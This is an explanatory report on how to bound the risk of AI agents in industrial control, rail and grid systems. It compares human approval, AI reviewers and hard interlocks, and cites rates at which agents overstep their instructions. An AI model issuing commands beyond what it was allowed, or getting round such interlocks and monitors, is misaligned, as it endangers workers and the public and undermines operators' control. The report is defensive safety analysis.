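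The record is even weaker evidence for language-model agents, because the controller at Yokkaichi has one narrow task and moves two valves. It cannot read an email, misinterpret a request or find another tool. A company can, however, copy the arrangement around the controller, including the long period in which people who had done the job by hand checked each recommendation.

Even those people found the controller hard to judge. During the 35 days, several operators called a colleague to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. It kept running, and they came to trust it. But an operator who cannot tell a clever move from a mistake is a weak safeguard, so the fixed limits matter a great deal.

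### Closing a gap of 77

The vessel's agent has 7.7 hazardous events a year, and this rate must fall by a factor of 77. The table lists possible measures, each applied alone except in one case that combines two.

| Measure | Hazardous events a year | Within the budget of 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | No |
| An operator approves every command | 6.7 | No |
| A second AI model reviews every command | 0.85 | No |
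| Bounds in the ordinary control software | Just over 0.77 | No |
| Write access in 950 tasks a year instead of 73,000 | 0.1 | Barely, if those tasks are typical |
| Write access in 7,300 tasks, plus bounds in the control software | 0.088 | Yes |
| A separate SIL 1 limit on the outlet valve | 0.088 at most | Yes |

The figures for the operator and the AI reviewer come from Anthropic's experiment with coding commands, so they are only a rough guide to how either would perform in a plant.

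Reducing write access, meaning the ability to change settings, is easy because most of an agent's tasks may only require it to read data. But the tasks that do require changes are unlikely to be typical. If all 950 of them were hurried restarts or similar work in which an agent is more likely to overstep, the agent would cause about 1.8 hazardous events a year, 18 times the budget.

On paper, combining a tenfold cut in write access with software bounds keeps the event rate within budget. The bounds must run on a controller that the agent cannot alter, and under IEC 61511 an analysis can credit them with slightly less than a tenfold reduction. Together, the two reductions would give just under 0.08 events a year, but the standard does not let an analysis assume less than 0.088 for an ordinary control system. That minimum leaves almost nothing in the budget for a jammed valve or a human error.

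The separate limit on the valve is the best option, even though the figure in the table is the same. It does not depend on guesses about the agent, and its test results still apply after the supplier updates the model. Engineers can also build it to SIL 2, which would cut events to fewer than 0.01 a year and leave most of the budget for other causes.

Several other measures should not be credited as safeguards. Telling the agent to be careful, or having it check its own commands, leaves the decision with the same model. Choosing a better model is worthwhile, but in AuthorizationBench the worst combination overstepped only about 2.5 times as often as the best. Improving the shutdown system would not reduce the number of hazardous events.

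### Switching equipment

Narrow bounds offer little protection when an agent starts motors or closes circuit breakers, because equipment that is either on or off can't be slightly wrong the way a setting can. The order of the commands matters too, since two commands that are each safe alone may be dangerous together.

The worst case is a machine that starts, or a cable that becomes live, while someone is working on it. Suppose an agent issues ten switching commands a day and breaks its instructions in 1.1 per cent of them. If one violation in ten energises the wrong equipment, and someone is working on that equipment 1 per cent of the time, the agent would endanger a worker about once in 26 years. The company's target for a fatal accident is one in 100,000 years. Safeguards that act before the switch closes must therefore reduce the risk by a factor of nearly 4,000, because no shutdown system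 can act after the current has reached the worker.

Maintenance crews can lock a breaker open by hand so that no software can close it. Elsewhere, a conventional interlock has to check each command against the state of the equipment. An agent could reasonably bring a spare pump into service if such an interlock checked its commands and the agent could not override it.

Railways have long relied on this separation. A signaller can request any route, and the interlocking blocks any that would conflict with another train's. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the train manufacturer Alstom, sets out the hazard rates that railway functions must meet. These rates fall into the same hourly bands as those in IEC 61508 and apply to each function separately. On the Copenhagen Metro, interlocking and speed control are at SIL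 4, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Door control is at SIL 3, which allows fewer than one in 10 million hours.

For a train that stops 30 times an hour, the limit for the doors allows one dangerous error in 300 million stops. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that AI models are usually 80 to 99 per cent accurate. At 99 per cent, a model controlling the doors would make a wrong decision about every three hours. Not all of these decisions would be dangerous, but far more would be than the limit allows. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues also report that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it, such as predicting when track equipment will need maintenance.

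An agent that requested train routes from a conventional interlocking could delay trains but not send two of them into each other, provided that it could not bypass the interlocking.

### Alarms and shutdown

An agent used as a shutdown function would have to act perhaps once a year and almost never fail. The vessel's existing shutdown system fails on one demand in 1,000. By the rule of three, an agent would need to handle 3,000 simulated demands without a failure to support the same figure, which is feasible. It is harder to show that those simulations resemble a real emergency, in which sensors may disagree and other alarms are sounding. The agent must also respond within a fixed time, and CISA warns that AI systems may miss the strict deadlines of industrial control.

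A shutdown function that learned in service would be even harder to justify. According to Adelard, assessors would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which would be infeasible in most cases. Nuclear regulators have not ruled out AI entirely. In September 2024, the British, Canadian and US regulators jointly published considerations for developing it, and the British regulator commissioned Adelard's report to find out how regulation could safely allow it.

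An agent can still provide an extra warning alongside the existing alarm, as long as nobody removes that alarm or counts the agent's warning in the safety analysis. But the agent may produce many more false alarms than real ones. If the pressure rises dangerously once a year, and the agent checks it every minute with one false alarm per 10,000 checks, operators will get about 53 false alarms for each real one. CISA advises operators to compare false alarms with the number of real events for this reason, and warns that alarm errors distract staff and can lead to further mistakes. A simple pressure switch would probably do the same job with fewer interruptions.

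### One model in fifty control rooms

So far the agent has worked at one site. Electricity, water and transport networks have many control rooms, and one supplier could provide the same model to all of them.

Suppose 50 regional control rooms use an agent to balance an electricity grid, and each agent wrongly cuts off its region once in ten years. Together they cause five regional blackouts a year on average. If the errors are independent, two regions fail on the same day about once in 30 years, and three about once in 6,800 years. If every error comes from a shared update or a false input, the average is still five regional blackouts a year, but all 50 regions fail together once in ten years.

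The average does not show how often regions fail together. If the grid could survive the loss of two regions on one day but not three, independent errors would bring it down once in about 6,800 years, while shared errors would do so once in ten years. Even if only 1 per cent of each agent's errors had a shared cause, all 50 regions would fail together once in 1,000 years. Testing one control room more thoroughly would not reveal this risk, because its own failure rate is the same in every case.

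Staggered updates help against faults that appear quickly. The network could update two control rooms a week and stop if a fault appeared in either, so that a bad update reached no more regions than the grid could safely lose. But updating 50 rooms would take 25 weeks, almost as long as the seven months between some recent versions of one model. A fault that appears only in the first hard frost could also go unnoticed at every stage.

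A false input is harder to contain, since a wrong weather forecast or forged price can reach every control room at once. Using models from different suppliers may make identical responses less common, but different models often make the same mistakes. Conventional limits offer better protection, provided they don't rely on the same forecast. For example, the network could cap the total supply that the agents may disconnect within ten minutes. This is like the bank's daily limit, but someone has to enforce it across companies.

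Agents can also fail together if they depend on a connection to the same supplier. CISA notes that some industrial devices now contain AI that may need internet access to work. It advises operators to ask whether a product can run on their own premises without a constant connection, and to make sure they can turn off its AI features. If fifty control rooms depended on one supplier's servers, an outage could disable all their agents in the same minute, and each room would need enough trained staff to take over immediately.

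### European rules for infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act counts an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component for electricity, gas, water or heating supplies, for road traffic, or for critical digital infrastructure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the requirements for these systems to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as lifts, the requirements start on 2 August 2028.

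It is not clear whether an agent that adjusts settings counts as a safety component. The amended law excludes systems used only for matters unrelated to safety, such as optimising performance, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that adjusted the pressure in a gas network to save energy would seem to be included, since its errors could cause an accident.

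Draft guidelines that the European Commission issued before the law was final take a narrower view. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, a system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and support or optimisation alone is not enough. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, includes an AI system that adjusts traffic lights. It excludes one that forecasts imbalances on the electricity grid because the link to harm is not direct, though it acknowledges that wrong forecasts could affect the grid's stability. A safety analyst would still have to count the demands that those forecasts caused.

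Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing an agent's language model would count as a significant change, although it would plainly change the agent's failure rate significantly. The technical standards that companies could use to show compliance are also late. As of October 2026, only one, on quality management, had appeared, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

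The draft guidelines also limit this category to operators that governments have designated as critical, as McCann FitzGerald points out. Fifty small water companies, none designated as critical on its own, could therefore all run the same agent outside these rules, and one bad update could disrupt the supply to all their customers on the same day.
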